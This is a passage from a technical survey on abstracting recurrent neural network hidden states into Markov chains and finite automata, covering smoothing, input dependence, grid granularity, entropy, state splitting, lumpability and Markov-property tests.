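| α = 1, all 40 states possible | 0.35 | 0.017 |
| α = 1, only two successors possible | 0.955 | 0.045 for the other possible successor, 0 elsewhere |

With α = 1 and all 40 successors allowed, the 39 unseen transitions together receive 65% of the probability. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* uses only a small constant. *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns chains from the behaviour of language-model agents, sets α to 1 but smooths only transitions that make sense for the task. Bazille and colleagues also require a list of possible successors, and they scale α so that the smoothing error is at most a tenth of the permitted sampling error. However, a list of possible successors is not normally available for regions of a hidden-state space.

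Smoothing can also add errors that the network never makes. In the odd-or-even MDP, for example, the traces might contain 98 zeros read in each state, none of which changed the state. With α = 1, the estimated probability that a 0 changes the state would be 1/100. On a string of a hundred zeros, the smoothed model would then have a 63% chance of switching state by mistake at least once.

Bayesian statistics gives the constant α a meaning. A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to each possible row of probabilities p(1), ..., p(k), proportional to

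p(1)^(α(1) − 1) × ... × p(k)^(α(k) − 1)

*Inferring Markov Chains* uses these distributions as priors, which express what the modeller assumes before seeing the data. Updating a prior with the data gives another Dirichlet distribution, with each α(j) replaced by α(j) + n(i, j). If every α(j) equals α, the smoothing formula above gives the mean of this new distribution. Setting α to 1 assumes that all possible rows are equally likely before any data are seen.

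This approach gives an interval as well as an estimate. In the example with 20 exits, an unseen transition has a 95% probability of being below 0.05 if all 40 successors are possible, and below 0.13 if only two are. The prior therefore matters a lot when data are scarce. In simulations with seven sets of agent traces, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* found that 95% intervals from Dirichlet distributions and from the bootstrap typically differed by about 0.01. Dependence within traces evidently mattered little there, but it may matter more for speech.

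Unseen transitions become far more common when a model has a separate matrix for each input word. Wei, Zhang and colleagues extracted such models in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (2023) by applying k-means to a network's output probabilities. Their dataset of news titles contained 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, and they estimated that about half the distinct words occurred no more than twice. With 40 abstract states, the matrix for such a word has no recorded transitions in at least 38 of its 40 rows.

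Filling these rows with zeros gave a fidelity of 26%, since the weights tended to vanish after an uncommon word. Filling them with equal probabilities raised fidelity to 60%. The paper's own method reached 80%. It uses the transitions that the same word caused in other states, gives more weight to states with similar outputs, and leaves some probability of staying in the current state.

For example, suppose a word's transition counts are (1, 3, 0) from the first state, (1, 1, 0) from the second and (0, 0, 0) from the third. If the first state gets twice the weight of the second, their weighted sum is (3, 7, 0), which gives probabilities of (0.3, 0.7, 0). Mixing these equally with staying in the same state gives (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) for the third state. The gain in fidelity suggests that a word often leads to similar transitions from similar states, but the filled-in probabilities are still guesses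 about transitions that were never recorded.

### The same network with different inputs

More data can reduce sampling error, but a DTMC's probabilities still depend on the inputs. For example, the odd-or-even network would have different transition probabilities on long random strings in which half the digits are 1s than on strings in which 90% are.

| | 50% ones | 90% ones |
|---|---|---|
| Even to odd, or odd to even (DTMC) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
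| No change of state (DTMC) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Odd after four digits, starting from even | 0.5 | 0.295 |
| Odd after five digits, starting from even | 0.5 | 0.664 |
| Change of state on reading a 1 (MDP) | 1 | 1 |

The network has the same weights in both columns. With enough data, each DTMC describes its own column accurately and the other poorly. Pooling equal amounts of both kinds of string gives a switching probability of 0.7, which is wrong for both. The MDP stays the same in this example, but if a region contains hidden states that behave differently, changing the inputs could change the mix of states in that region and therefore the MDP's probabilities.

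Du and colleagues estimated the probabilities from training inputs because, they say, these best reflect a trained network's characteristics. The resulting probabilities apply to later inputs only if those inputs resemble the training inputs. Song and colleagues use this dependence by treating the probability of a transition as a sign of whether an input resembles the training data. Wei and colleagues added sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or by an "unknown" marker. This raised fidelity on the news titles from 82% to 84% in a later version of their model, but the probabilities no longer described only the original inputs.

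*ProbGuard* offers a statistical guarantee called "probably approximately correct", which keeps the error below a chosen bound with a chosen confidence. It defines that confidence over the random process that produced the training traces, so the guarantee doesn't cover a different mix of tasks.

### Does the chain over-approximate the network?

Du and colleagues describe their abstract model as an over-approximation of the observed traces. In formal verification, a model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more, so if the model can't reach a forbidden state, the system can't either.

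The claim is correct for the recorded traces because every recorded move has a count of at least 1 and therefore a positive probability, which makes every recorded trace a possible path through the chain. The chain also allows paths that no trace followed. In the four-state example, it can alternate between states 0 and 1 any number of times, but the three traces contain only finitely many such moves. This is why Du and colleagues say that the model also captures potential traces that the training data didn't produce.

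The chain doesn't capture all of the network's possible behaviors. Suppose someone records the odd-or-even network only on strings of 0s. The chain then stays in "even" with probability 1, and a model checker would report that the network can never output "odd", even though a single 1 in the input would make it do so. The chain also leaves out any trace that enters one of the unvisited cells that Du and colleagues search for in testing.

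Counts can at least put an upper bound on the probability of a missing transition. If a transition never appears in n independent exits from a state, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 738 exits, the bound is 0.4%, so the transition could still occur about once in every 250 exits. The bound applies only to inputs like those already seen. Song and colleagues directly count the states and transitions that appear in test data but not in the model.

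Smoothing every entry of a k-means chain would make every path through its states possible, so the chain would over-approximate the network's abstract traces but rule out no path. On a grid, smoothing the known states wouldn't guarantee an over-approximation, because a new input can still reach a cell that the chain doesn't contain. A useful over-approximation would need a transition from one region to another whenever some hidden state in the first, combined with some permitted input, leads to the second. Counting recorded moves can't identify all of these transitions, so the function f would have to be analyzed over whole regions.

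## How does a finer or coarser division change the chain's size and determinism?

Going from a (3, 10) grid to a (6, 10) grid raises the number of possible cells, m^k, from a thousand to a million. But the chain includes only the cells that some trace visited, so its size also depends on the data. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues count the states and transitions for 13 grids on four networks. The table shows the counts for their largest network, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.1.1. Dividing states by cells gives the share of cells visited, and dividing transitions by states gives the average number of different successors per state.

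| Grid | Cells | States | Share visited | Transitions | Successors per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 25 | 26 | – | 187 | 7.2 |
| (2, 10) | 100 | 88 | 88% | 1,067 | 12.1 |
| (2, 20) | 400 | 325 | 81% | 8,185 | 25.2 |
| (2, 40) | 1,600 | 1,221 | 76% | 74,936 | 61.4 |
| (2, 80) | 6,400 | 4,700 | 73% | 733,007 | 156 |
| (3, 5) | 125 | 107 | 86% | 1,416 | 13.2 |
| (3, 10) | 1,000 | 595 | 60% | 13,643 | 22.9 |
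| (3, 20) | 8,000 | 3,811 | 48% | 179,925 | 47.2 |
| (3, 40) | 64,000 | 26,154 | 41% | 2,480,927 | 94.9 |
| (3, 80) | 512,000 | 183,724 | 36% | 18,408,782 | 100 |
| (6, 10) | 1 million | 65,550 | 6.6% | 2,567,944 | 39.2 |
| (6, 20) | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 2.1% | 23,057,145 | 16.8 |
| (6, 40) | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 0.39% | 38,324,511 | 2.4 |

The first row lists 26 states for a grid with 25 cells. The other three networks have 27, 28 and 28 states on the same grid, and Du and colleagues don't explain the extra ones. One to three extra states would hardly affect the figures for the larger grids.

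Doubling m multiplies the number of cells by 2^k, but the number of states grows more slowly. On three components, each doubling from m = 10 upwards multiplies the cells by 8 and the states by 6.4 to 7.0. On six components, going from m = 20 to m = 40 multiplies the cells by 64 and the states by only 11.5. This is partly because the hidden vectors don't fill the space evenly and partly because there are too few of them. In their 2018 work on a later version of the recogniser, DeepSpeech 0.3.0, Du and colleagues recorded about 90 billion numbers in vectors of 2,048 entries, or about 44 million vectors. Even if each fell in a different cell, that many vectors would reach only about 1.1% of the cells in the (6, 40) grid.

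The transition matrix also becomes sparser as the division gets finer. Its share of nonzero entries falls from 28% on the (2, 5) grid to 3.3% on the (2, 80) grid and about 0.000015% on the (6, 40) grid, where a full matrix would need 2.5 × 10^14 entries.

### Why the number of successors rises and then falls

The average number of successors per state rises from about 7 on the (2, 5) grid to 156 on the (2, 80) grid. It is 100 on the (3, 80) grid and only 2.4 on the (6, 40) grid.

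Halving the interval width on two components cuts each cell into four. If the next hidden vectors from a state stayed as spread out as before, they would fall into about four times as many cells. If the next position depended smoothly on the two components alone, the number of successors would hardly change, because the vectors from a cell half as wide would land in an area about half as wide. The number of successors actually grows by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.5, so something besides the two components must also affect the next position, such as the input or the components that PCA discarded.

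A simpler explanation for the fall is that a state can't have more different successors than recorded exits. Suppose a state has 100 equally likely successors. After 1,000 exits, nearly all of them will have appeared, but after three exits the average number seen is 2.97. As the cells shrink, each state has fewer recorded exits, and eventually this limit affects the number of successors seen more than the network's behaviour does.

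The (6, 40) grid seems to have reached that point. For DeepSpeech 0.3.0, it has 14.3 million states and 37.6 million transitions, or 2.6 successors per state. If the pool held about 44 million vectors, as in the 2018 work, each state had only about three exits, far too few for accurate probabilities. There would also be 85 different transitions for every 100 recorded moves, so few transitions occurred more than once. In a deterministic chain, by contrast, all exits from a state would lead to the same successor. (The pools may not be identical. Both papers report 3,291 states for this network on the (3, 20) grid, but on the (3, 10) grid one reports 553 and the other 533.)

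The two image classifiers have smaller pools, and their successor counts start to fall on coarser grids.

| Grid | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Image LSTM | Image GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| (2, 40) | 61.4 | 33.5 | 21.8 | 46.3 |
| (2, 80) | 156 | 74.5 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| (3, 20) | 47.2 | 38.9 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| (3, 80) | 100 | 105 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| (6, 40) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

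Between the (3, 80) and (6, 40) grids, the number of cells grows 8,000-fold, but the LSTM's transitions increase by only 7% and the GRU's by 2%. Almost every distinct move in the pool evidently had its own transition already. (The classifiers' parameter counts imply that they read each image in 28 rows, so the 60,000 training images should give about 1.6 million moves. The chains have only about 220,000 transitions, so either many moves were identical or the count used fewer images.)

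An average of 1.04 successors per state could reflect the fineness of the division rather than determinism in the network. If every hidden vector had its own cell, every transition probability would be 1 for any network, and even for a list of random vectors, because the chain would just copy the recorded traces. One way to detect this is to run new sequences and count how often a known state leads to a successor already in the chain. Another is to sample the same number of exits from each state on both grids before counting successors.

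Chains of similar size are easier to compare because their states have similar numbers of possible successors. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, the (2, 80) grid has 4,700 states with an average of 156 successors each, while the (3, 20) grid has 3,811 states with an average of 47. The (3, 20) grid also has fewer successors per state for the other three networks. Adding a third component therefore seems to restrict the next state more than dividing the first two very finely.

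### Two sources of chance

A DTMC's probabilities combine variation in the inputs with the effect of merging different hidden states. Conditional entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, can separate the two. Let S be the current abstract state, X the next input and S' the next abstract state. The average uncertainty about the next state is

H(S' | S) = − Σ over s of Pr(s) × Σ over s' of Pr(s' | s) log₂ Pr(s' | s)

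Now consider the uncertainty about the next state and the input together. We can add it up in either order, starting with the input or with the next state:

H(S', X | S) = H(X | S) + H(S' | S, X)

H(S', X | S) = H(S' | S) + H(X | S, S')

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

H(S' | S) = [H(X | S) − H(X | S, S')] + H(S' | S, X)

The expression in brackets is the conditional mutual information I(S'; X | S), so

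H(S' | S) = I(S'; X | S) + H(S' | S, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that disappears once the input is known. It depends on how varied the inputs are and how strongly they affect the next state, so a large value does not mean the partition is flawed. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when both the state and the input are known. It is zero exactly when the chain has input determinism, meaning that every pair of abstract state and input that occurs determines the next abstract state.

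Since the network itself is deterministic, the second term can only come from differences between hidden states in the same region.

The four-state example by Du and colleagues contains both kinds of uncertainty. In the DTMC, state 1 has four equally likely moves, which amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. In the MDP from their 2018 paper, this state has two possible inputs. One leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and the other leads to state 0 or state 1, also with equal probability. Knowing the input therefore reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.

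For the odd-or-even network, suppose each digit is a 1 with probability 1/2. The table shows the entropy in bits for five ways of dividing its hidden states.

| Regions | Total | From the input | From merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even and odd | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even and odd, with a random fifth of the "even" vectors on the wrong side | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Even and odd, each divided by the last digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
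| Even and odd, each divided by the digit before the last | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The chain in the first row is perfectly deterministic only because its single state merges even and odd. In the third row, the cut is in the wrong place and the chain has lost its input determinism. The DTMC's total uncertainty is still slightly lower than for the correct partition, so comparing totals would make the wrong partition look slightly better.

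The last two rows both refine the correct partition. Splitting it by the last digit doesn't reduce input determinism, because the next input becomes the new last digit. Splitting it by the second-to-last digit does, because the next state then depends on the current last digit, which the abstract state doesn't record. A finer partition can thus have less input determinism than a coarser one.

To see why in general, let T be the state in a finer partition and S the coarser state that contains it. Knowing T instead of S can't make the next coarse state harder to predict:

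H(S' | T, X) ≤ H(S' | S, X)

But the finer chain has to predict the next fine state, which is at least as hard as predicting the next coarse one:

H(T' | T, X) ≥ H(S' | T, X)

A finer grid can make the chain more or less deterministic overall, so a fair comparison of two grids must use the same prediction target for both, such as the next state on the coarser grid or the network's output.

Anything missing from the recorded vectors also adds to the second term. With k fixed, no value of m can separate two hidden states that differ only in components that PCA discarded. The cell state of an LSTM may also be missing. DeepStellar's image LSTM has 81,674 trainable parameters, which fits 128 units, so its full state has 256 numbers, but the recorded vectors have only 128. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 reads recordings in both directions. Part of its hidden vector therefore depends on later sounds, so the current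 vector and the next input don't fully determine the next vector.

The successor counts in DeepStellar combine both terms, and Du and colleagues didn't report them separately. Their shorter paper on the tool lists labelling each transition with its input as future work. Their 2018 MDP keeps inputs but groups them into abstract inputs, in the same way as the hidden states. Some grouping is unavoidable for speech, where exactly the same sound frame rarely occurs twice, but it adds uncertainty because inputs in one group can have different effects.

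Sparse data also distort the entropy estimates. If a state and an input occur together only once, the estimated uncertainty about the next state is zero, even if the same pair could lead to different next states. The estimate of the second term can therefore fall towards zero on a very fine grid without the chain becoming more deterministic.

### Splitting the states that cause trouble

When only a few regions cause the conflicts, making every region smaller can restore input determinism, but it adds more states than necessary. Another method starts with a coarse partition and splits only the regions that cause conflicts. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use this method in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* to build transducers, which are automata that write output symbols as they read input symbols. One of their tasks is inflection, such as turning "run" and the tags for third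 person singular present into "runs". Their transducers need input determinism because each input string must have only one output.

Ginn and colleagues begin by training a simple recurrent network on the task. They add a penalty on large weight matrices to encourage the hidden states to settle near fixed points, as they would in a finite-state machine. They then apply k-means to the hidden vectors, with at least 50 clusters, and process the clusters as follows:

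1. Starting from the initial state, look at each input symbol and find the transitions that occur more often than a threshold.
2. If there is only one, keep it, delete the rarer ones and go on to the state it leads to.
3. If there are several, train a support vector machine or a logistic regression to separate the hidden vectors according to the transition they take, and split the cluster accordingly.
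4. Check the states that lead into the split cluster again, since their transitions may now go to different parts of it.
5. When no conflicts remain, remove unreachable states and merge equivalent ones.

Suppose a cluster for the odd-or-even network contains 60 "odd" vectors and 40 "even" ones. When the network reads a 1, the odd vectors go to one state and the even vectors to another. With a threshold of 10, both transitions count, and a logistic regression can learn to separate the two groups. If the cluster instead contained 60 odd vectors and one even vector, the method would delete the single conflicting transition.

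The threshold therefore determines how much of the disagreement becomes new states and how much is discarded as noise. Ginn and colleagues try thresholds from 2 to 50 on each dataset, and also try no splitting. The final transducer is deterministic by construction, so its determinism isn't evidence that the network behaves like a finite-state machine.

For inflection, the extracted transducers produced the correct form for 76% of test items, averaged over the 22 languages with reported results. Transducers written by linguistics students reached 90%, and OSTIA, an older algorithm that learns transducers by merging states without a neural network, reached 16%. But the extracted transducers tended to be large. For Cebuano, the extracted and handwritten transducers both scored 86.5%, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30.

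It isn't clear how much splitting contributed to these scores. Ginn and colleagues tested the effects of the alignment method, the training task and additional synthetic strings, but didn't compare the same transducers with and without splitting.

Splitting also can't help when identical hidden states need different outputs. In a task that converts spelling to pronunciation, the "c" in "cat" becomes a "k" sound and the "c" in "cent" becomes an "s" sound. The network reads from left to right, so its hidden state is the same after the "c" in either word, and no classifier can separate the two cases. Accuracy on this task ranged from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output until the next letters are known, or using a network that reads in both directions.

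They chose simple networks, arguing that the memory cells of LSTMs and GRUs violate the assumption that the next hidden state depends only on the current one. This is true of an LSTM if the recorded vector omits its cell state, but not of a GRU, which carries no memory besides its hidden state.

Splitting can also aim for accurate robustness estimates instead of determinism. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds an MDP that estimates how likely a text classifier is to keep its output when one word changes. It compares the MDP's estimates with the results of actually replacing words, and refines the source state of a transition when the difference is too large. It repeats this until the error falls below a threshold. The resulting MDPs were at most half the size of equally accurate MDPs made by refining states at random. But a region whose hidden states are all about equally robust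 can pass this test without input determinism.

### When more clusters give fewer states

A model can divide a region by how the network got there rather than by the position of the hidden vectors, as the PFAs extracted by Dong and colleagues do. Their algorithm merges two histories only if they end in the same cluster, so it can split a cluster into several states but never combines clusters.

Each automaton has one start state, one end state for each of the two labels, and at least one state per cluster, so an automaton with K clusters has at least K + 3 states. The table compares this minimum with the sizes that Dong and colleagues report for GRUs trained on two artificial tasks and two sets of film reviews.

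| Clusters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible automaton | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tomita grammars (simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s) | 5 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Balanced parentheses | 5 | 10 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 5 | 11 | 18 | 12 | 48 |
| IMDB reviews | 5 | 46 | 46 | 567 | 1,505 |

For balanced parentheses, the automaton shrinks from 26 states with six clusters to 13 with ten. Dong and colleagues explain that its size depends on the amount of merging as well as the number of clusters. With six clusters, the algorithm needed 17 states beyond the minimum to distinguish different histories, but with ten it needed none. The finer clusters apparently captured differences that the coarser model needed those extra states to represent. Fidelity on this task also improved as the number of clusters increased.

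The IMDB automaton grew from 5 states to 1,505, although its training set contained only 3,730 reviews. Its fidelity sometimes fell as clusters were added. Dong and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm failed to find a concise model of such a complicated network.

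## Is the resulting process really a Markov chain?

If the elements of an input sequence are independent draws from one distribution, the full hidden state of a recurrent network is a Markov process. The network computes h(t+1) from h(t) and x(t+1), and x(t+1) is independent of everything before it. For any set A of hidden states, therefore,

Pr(h(t+1) in A | h(t), h(t−1), ..., h(0)) = Pr(f(h(t), X) in A)

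where X is a new draw from the input distribution. The earlier hidden states don't appear on the right-hand side.

The sequence of abstract states doesn't automatically have the Markov property. The current region alone doesn't determine where in it the hidden state lies, and the previous regions may help narrow down the location. If hidden states in different parts of the region tend to move to different regions, this extra information changes the probabilities of the next move.

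### When merged states still form a chain

The standard condition comes from the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. Merging the states of a Markov chain into blocks gives another Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution, exactly when the following holds for every pair of blocks A and B:

Σ over j in B of P(i, j) is the same for every state i in A

A chain that meets this condition is lumpable for those blocks. States in the same block may have different probabilities of moving to individual states, as long as their total probabilities of moving into each block agree. For a network with independent inputs, the condition is that Pr(f(h, X) in B) is the same for every hidden state h in A.

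For example, a network might read the digits 0, 1 and 2 and report whether their sum so far is divisible by three. It would need three states, one for each remainder. Its output is the same for remainders 1 and 2, so a coarse partition might merge those two states. The table shows the transition probabilities for two kinds of input.

| Digits | From remainder | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
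| Half 0s, a quarter each 1s and 2s | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Half 0s, half 1s | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With all three digits, remainders 1 and 2 both lead to remainder 0 with probability 1/4, so the merged process is a Markov chain. With only 0s and 1s, it is not, because remainder 1 never leads directly to remainder 0, while remainder 2 does so half the time.

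Counting transitions gives the same two-state matrix for both kinds of input. On long strings of 0s and 1s, the network is at remainders 1 and 2 equally often, so the estimated probability of going from the merged region to remainder 0 is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is again 1/4. Starting from remainder 0, the matrix gives a probability of 3/8 of being there again after two digits. That is correct for the inputs with all three digits, but the true probability for strings of 0s and 1s is 1/4.

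Independent inputs and input determinism together guarantee lumpability, because each input then sends all hidden states in a region to the same next region. Lumpability can also hold without input determinism. With all three digits, the region that merges remainders 1 and 2 lacks input determinism, because a 1 leads from remainder 1 to remainder 2 but from remainder 2 to remainder 0. The DTMC is still Markov because 1s and 2s are equally common.

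An MDP needs a stricter condition, called bisimulation. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) defines two states as equivalent under bisimulation if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. If the digit counts as the action, remainders 1 and 2 fail this test for both kinds of input, so a partition that is right for a DTMC can be wrong for an MDP.

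Few partitions of a trained network are likely to satisfy lumpability exactly, but a small violation causes limited error over a few steps. Suppose that, for every hidden state in every region, the true probability of moving into any given set of regions is within ε of the chain's value. With independent inputs, each step then adds at most ε to the error, so the chain's probabilities after n steps are off by at most nε. For the strings of 0s and 1s above, ε is 1/4, so the bound after two steps is 1/2, while the actual error was 1/8. The bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/ε. Recorded traces also can't establish ε, because they contain only some of the hidden states in each region.

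### Inputs that depend on one another

Even a perfect partition can give a process that isn't Markov. This happens with the alternating string 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., but a weaker dependence between inputs is enough. In the odd-or-even network with its two correct regions, if each digit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and 0s and 1s are equally common overall, the network changes state on half of all steps. Every entry of the fitted matrix is then 1/2, so the chain gives a probability of 1/2 for being in the same state after two steps. The true probability is 0.9, because the network returns to the same state whenever the two digits are equal, since 00 changes nothing and 11 switches the state twice.

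| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being in the same state | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.756 |
| Fitted chain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adjusting the boundary between even and odd would not help, because the missing information is the last digit. Words and speech sounds depend on context from much further back, so this problem affects most practical uses of these networks.

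Using a single matrix also means assuming that the transition probabilities are the same at every position in the sequence. The image classifiers that Du and colleagues tested read an image row by row. Such a network might switch between two regions with probability 0.1 in the upper half of the image and 0.9 in the lower half. Pooling the rows would then give a switching probability of 0.5 and a two-step return probability of 0.5, although the true return probability within either half is 0.82.

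The fixed starting vector can cause a similar problem even if the inputs are identically distributed. Suppose the remainder network reads only 0s and 1s. If it is in the merged region after one digit, the remainder must be 1, so the next digit can't bring the sum to remainder 0. If it is in the merged region after two digits, the next digit brings the sum to remainder 0 with probability 1/6, and after three digits the probability is 1/4. The fitted probability therefore depends partly on how long the recorded sequences are.

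Adding the row number to the abstract state would remove the dependence on position. But with 28 rows, the chain could have up to 28 times as many states, each with far fewer recorded transitions out of it. Dividing the image into two or three bands of rows would add fewer states, and is a workable compromise if the network behaves similarly within each band.

### Does the partition create the machine?

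Kolen raises a more fundamental objection to extracted machines. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. An extraction method that groups hidden states by distance uses a different criterion, so it can group states that would produce different outputs or separate states that would always produce the same ones.

His example is a small network with three hidden units and no input, whose output depends on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. They all gave the same output at first, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states that the network reaches. A finer partition only delays this spread. Distances between nearby states grow exponentially, so each time the regions are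 made ten times narrower, the delay grows by roughly the same number of steps.

This is a serious problem for a deterministic automaton, but a DTMC can represent divergence with transition probabilities. In one of Kolen's examples, the rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the integer part. Cutting the interval at 1/3 and 2/3 gives three regions, and each maps onto two of the three, with half its points going to each. If the starting number is uniformly distributed, a three-state chain whose transitions all have probability 1/2 describes the sequence of regions exactly, although the rule itself is deterministic.

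But whether the process is a first-order Markov chain depends on where the cuts are. With a single cut at 0.4, the same rule gives a process that isn't one, because a number in the upper region moves to the lower region with probability 1/2 if it has just come from there, and with probability 1/4 if it was already in the upper region.

In Kolen's other argument, a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer regularly writes down r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the two lengths differ by at most one. If the observer collects the runs from many points with different speeds, the resulting language is context-free, so a machine needs a stack as memory to recognise it. With three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class. The motion is the same in both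 cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the way the observer divides the circle.

The example depends partly on pooling speeds. At a fixed speed and sampling rate, two regions produce at most three kinds of run pair, which a finite-state machine can list. Still, the example makes it hard to claim that a network contains a particular kind of machine merely because one partition produced that machine.

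Casey (1996) gave the main theoretical reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*. He proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic those of the smallest deterministic machine that can do the same computation. "Robustly" means that the computation stays correct when noise of limited size disturbs the hidden state, as Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) explain in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*. The regions of hidden states that correspond to the machine's states are then disjoint, and each contains more than isolated points. For such networks, an observer using a fine enough grid will find the machine rather than invent it. In *Correction to Proof*, Casey (1998) repaired the proof of a related corollary, that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only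 finite-state computations.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) turns Casey's result into conditions for a network to behave as a finite-state machine. The central condition is that each input symbol must send every point of a region, including points that no training sequence reaches, into the same next region. This is input determinism for the whole region. A network that meets this condition and receives independent inputs therefore also gives a true Markov chain.

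However, Casey's theorem doesn't show that trained networks are robust. Carrasco and colleagues report that clusters often look clear on strings about as long as the training strings, but blur and finally merge on longer ones. The kind of noise also matters, because *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* proves that networks with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, can't recognise many of the languages that finite automata can.

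In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) tested whether a network is a finite-state machine. They first divided the hidden states into two regions, those where the network accepts a string and those where it rejects it. They then split each region according to where a 0 and a 1 lead, and repeated this until all the states in a region led to the same region on each symbol. If this process stops, the resulting automaton models the network exactly. On a computer, they had to approximate the hidden space with a lattice of points, on which the process always stops, so they compared a 200 × 200 lattice with a 500 × 500 one. An automaton that keeps growing as the lattice gets finer suggests that the network isn't a finite-state machine.

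They trained seven networks with two hidden units on small sets of strings from the Tomita languages. Once the networks had learned these strings, only two appeared to be finite-state machines. The automata from the other five grew by a factor of 2.6 to 5.5 at the higher resolution, in one case from 7,123 states to 39,200. With more training, two of the five settled into machines with three and four states, while the other three had not after 10,000 rounds. In one of the two that settled, an update that moved the weights by a distance of only 0.004 reduced the largest automaton from 2,564 states to four.

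So Kolen's concern applied to some of these networks and Casey's theorem to others, and the two groups couldn't be distinguished by good performance on the training strings. Blair and Pollack stress that their test is evidence rather than proof, and they don't claim that it is efficient in higher dimensions. Kolen allows one exception, for an engineer who trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then discards the network, because that engineer needn't care whether the machine describes the network.

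### Testing the Markov property

For a large network, testing the chain directly is more practical than proving properties of its regions. If the process is Markov with constant transition probabilities, its n-step transition matrix is the nth power of its one-step matrix. The test compares the fraction of visits to state i that lead to state j after exactly n steps with the corresponding entry of P̂^n, where P̂ is the estimated one-step matrix, preferably on held-out sequences. A bootstrap over whole sequences shows how much of the difference could be sampling error.

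The chain must be compared with the network at several values of n, the number of steps. In the repeated-digit example, the two agree perfectly at one, three and five steps but disagree badly at two.

Molecular dynamics offers a more developed version of this practice. Researchers there simulate a molecule's motion, divide its possible shapes into regions and count the moves between them to build a Markov state model. They count over a lag of τ time steps rather than a single one. They then convert each eigenvalue λ(τ) of the resulting matrix, other than the one that equals 1, into an implied timescale:

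t(τ) = −τ / ln λ(τ)

The implied timescale t = −τ/ln|λ|, where τ is the lag and λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, measures how long the process associated with λ takes to fade. In a Markov process, multiplying the lag by n raises λ to the nth power, so t stays the same. Researchers lengthen the lag until the slowest timescales level off and then run the multi-step test.

A longer lag also works for the repeated digits if it is even. Counting over two steps gives a probability of 0.9 of staying in the same state, so λ = 0.8 and t is about 9 steps. Lags of four and six give the same t, and the states at every second step form an exact Markov chain. A longer odd lag makes the model worse. At a lag of three, for example, λ and t are both 0.

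Models of molecules don't normally have this problem because they assume continuous motion in thermal equilibrium, with every move as frequent as its reverse. These assumptions rule out alternation between good and bad lags. According to the field's error bounds, which use the same assumptions, the error falls as the regions follow the slowest changes in the molecule more closely. It also falls as the lag grows, because the molecule's position after a longer lag depends less on where it entered a region.

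A recurrent network usually violates these assumptions. Its transitions depend on inputs, and it rarely moves between two states equally often in each direction. It also starts from a fixed vector and may stop after 28 rows or a few dozen words, long before reaching any equilibrium. A long lag can also skip steps that matter, since a single "not" may decide whether a review is positive. The error bounds therefore don't carry over to networks, although the multi-step test does.

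Another test compares models with different amounts of memory. A first-order model predicts the next abstract state from the current one, and a second-order model also uses the one before it. The score is the average negative log-likelihood on held-out sequences, where lower is better. For the repeated digits, the first-order model scores 0.693 nats per step and the second-order model 0.325, so it is easy to detect that the first-order model lacks useful memory.

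*Markovian Circuit Tracing* applies this test to four k-means states from small transformers. The transformers were trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden chain produces the visible symbols. The paper uses three settings, which differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the chain's state.

| Symbols reveal the state | Gain from knowing the current abstract state | Further gain from the one before |
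|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.104 | 0.0106 |
| Moderately | 0.0323 | 0.0049 |
| Hardly | 0.00035 | slightly negative |

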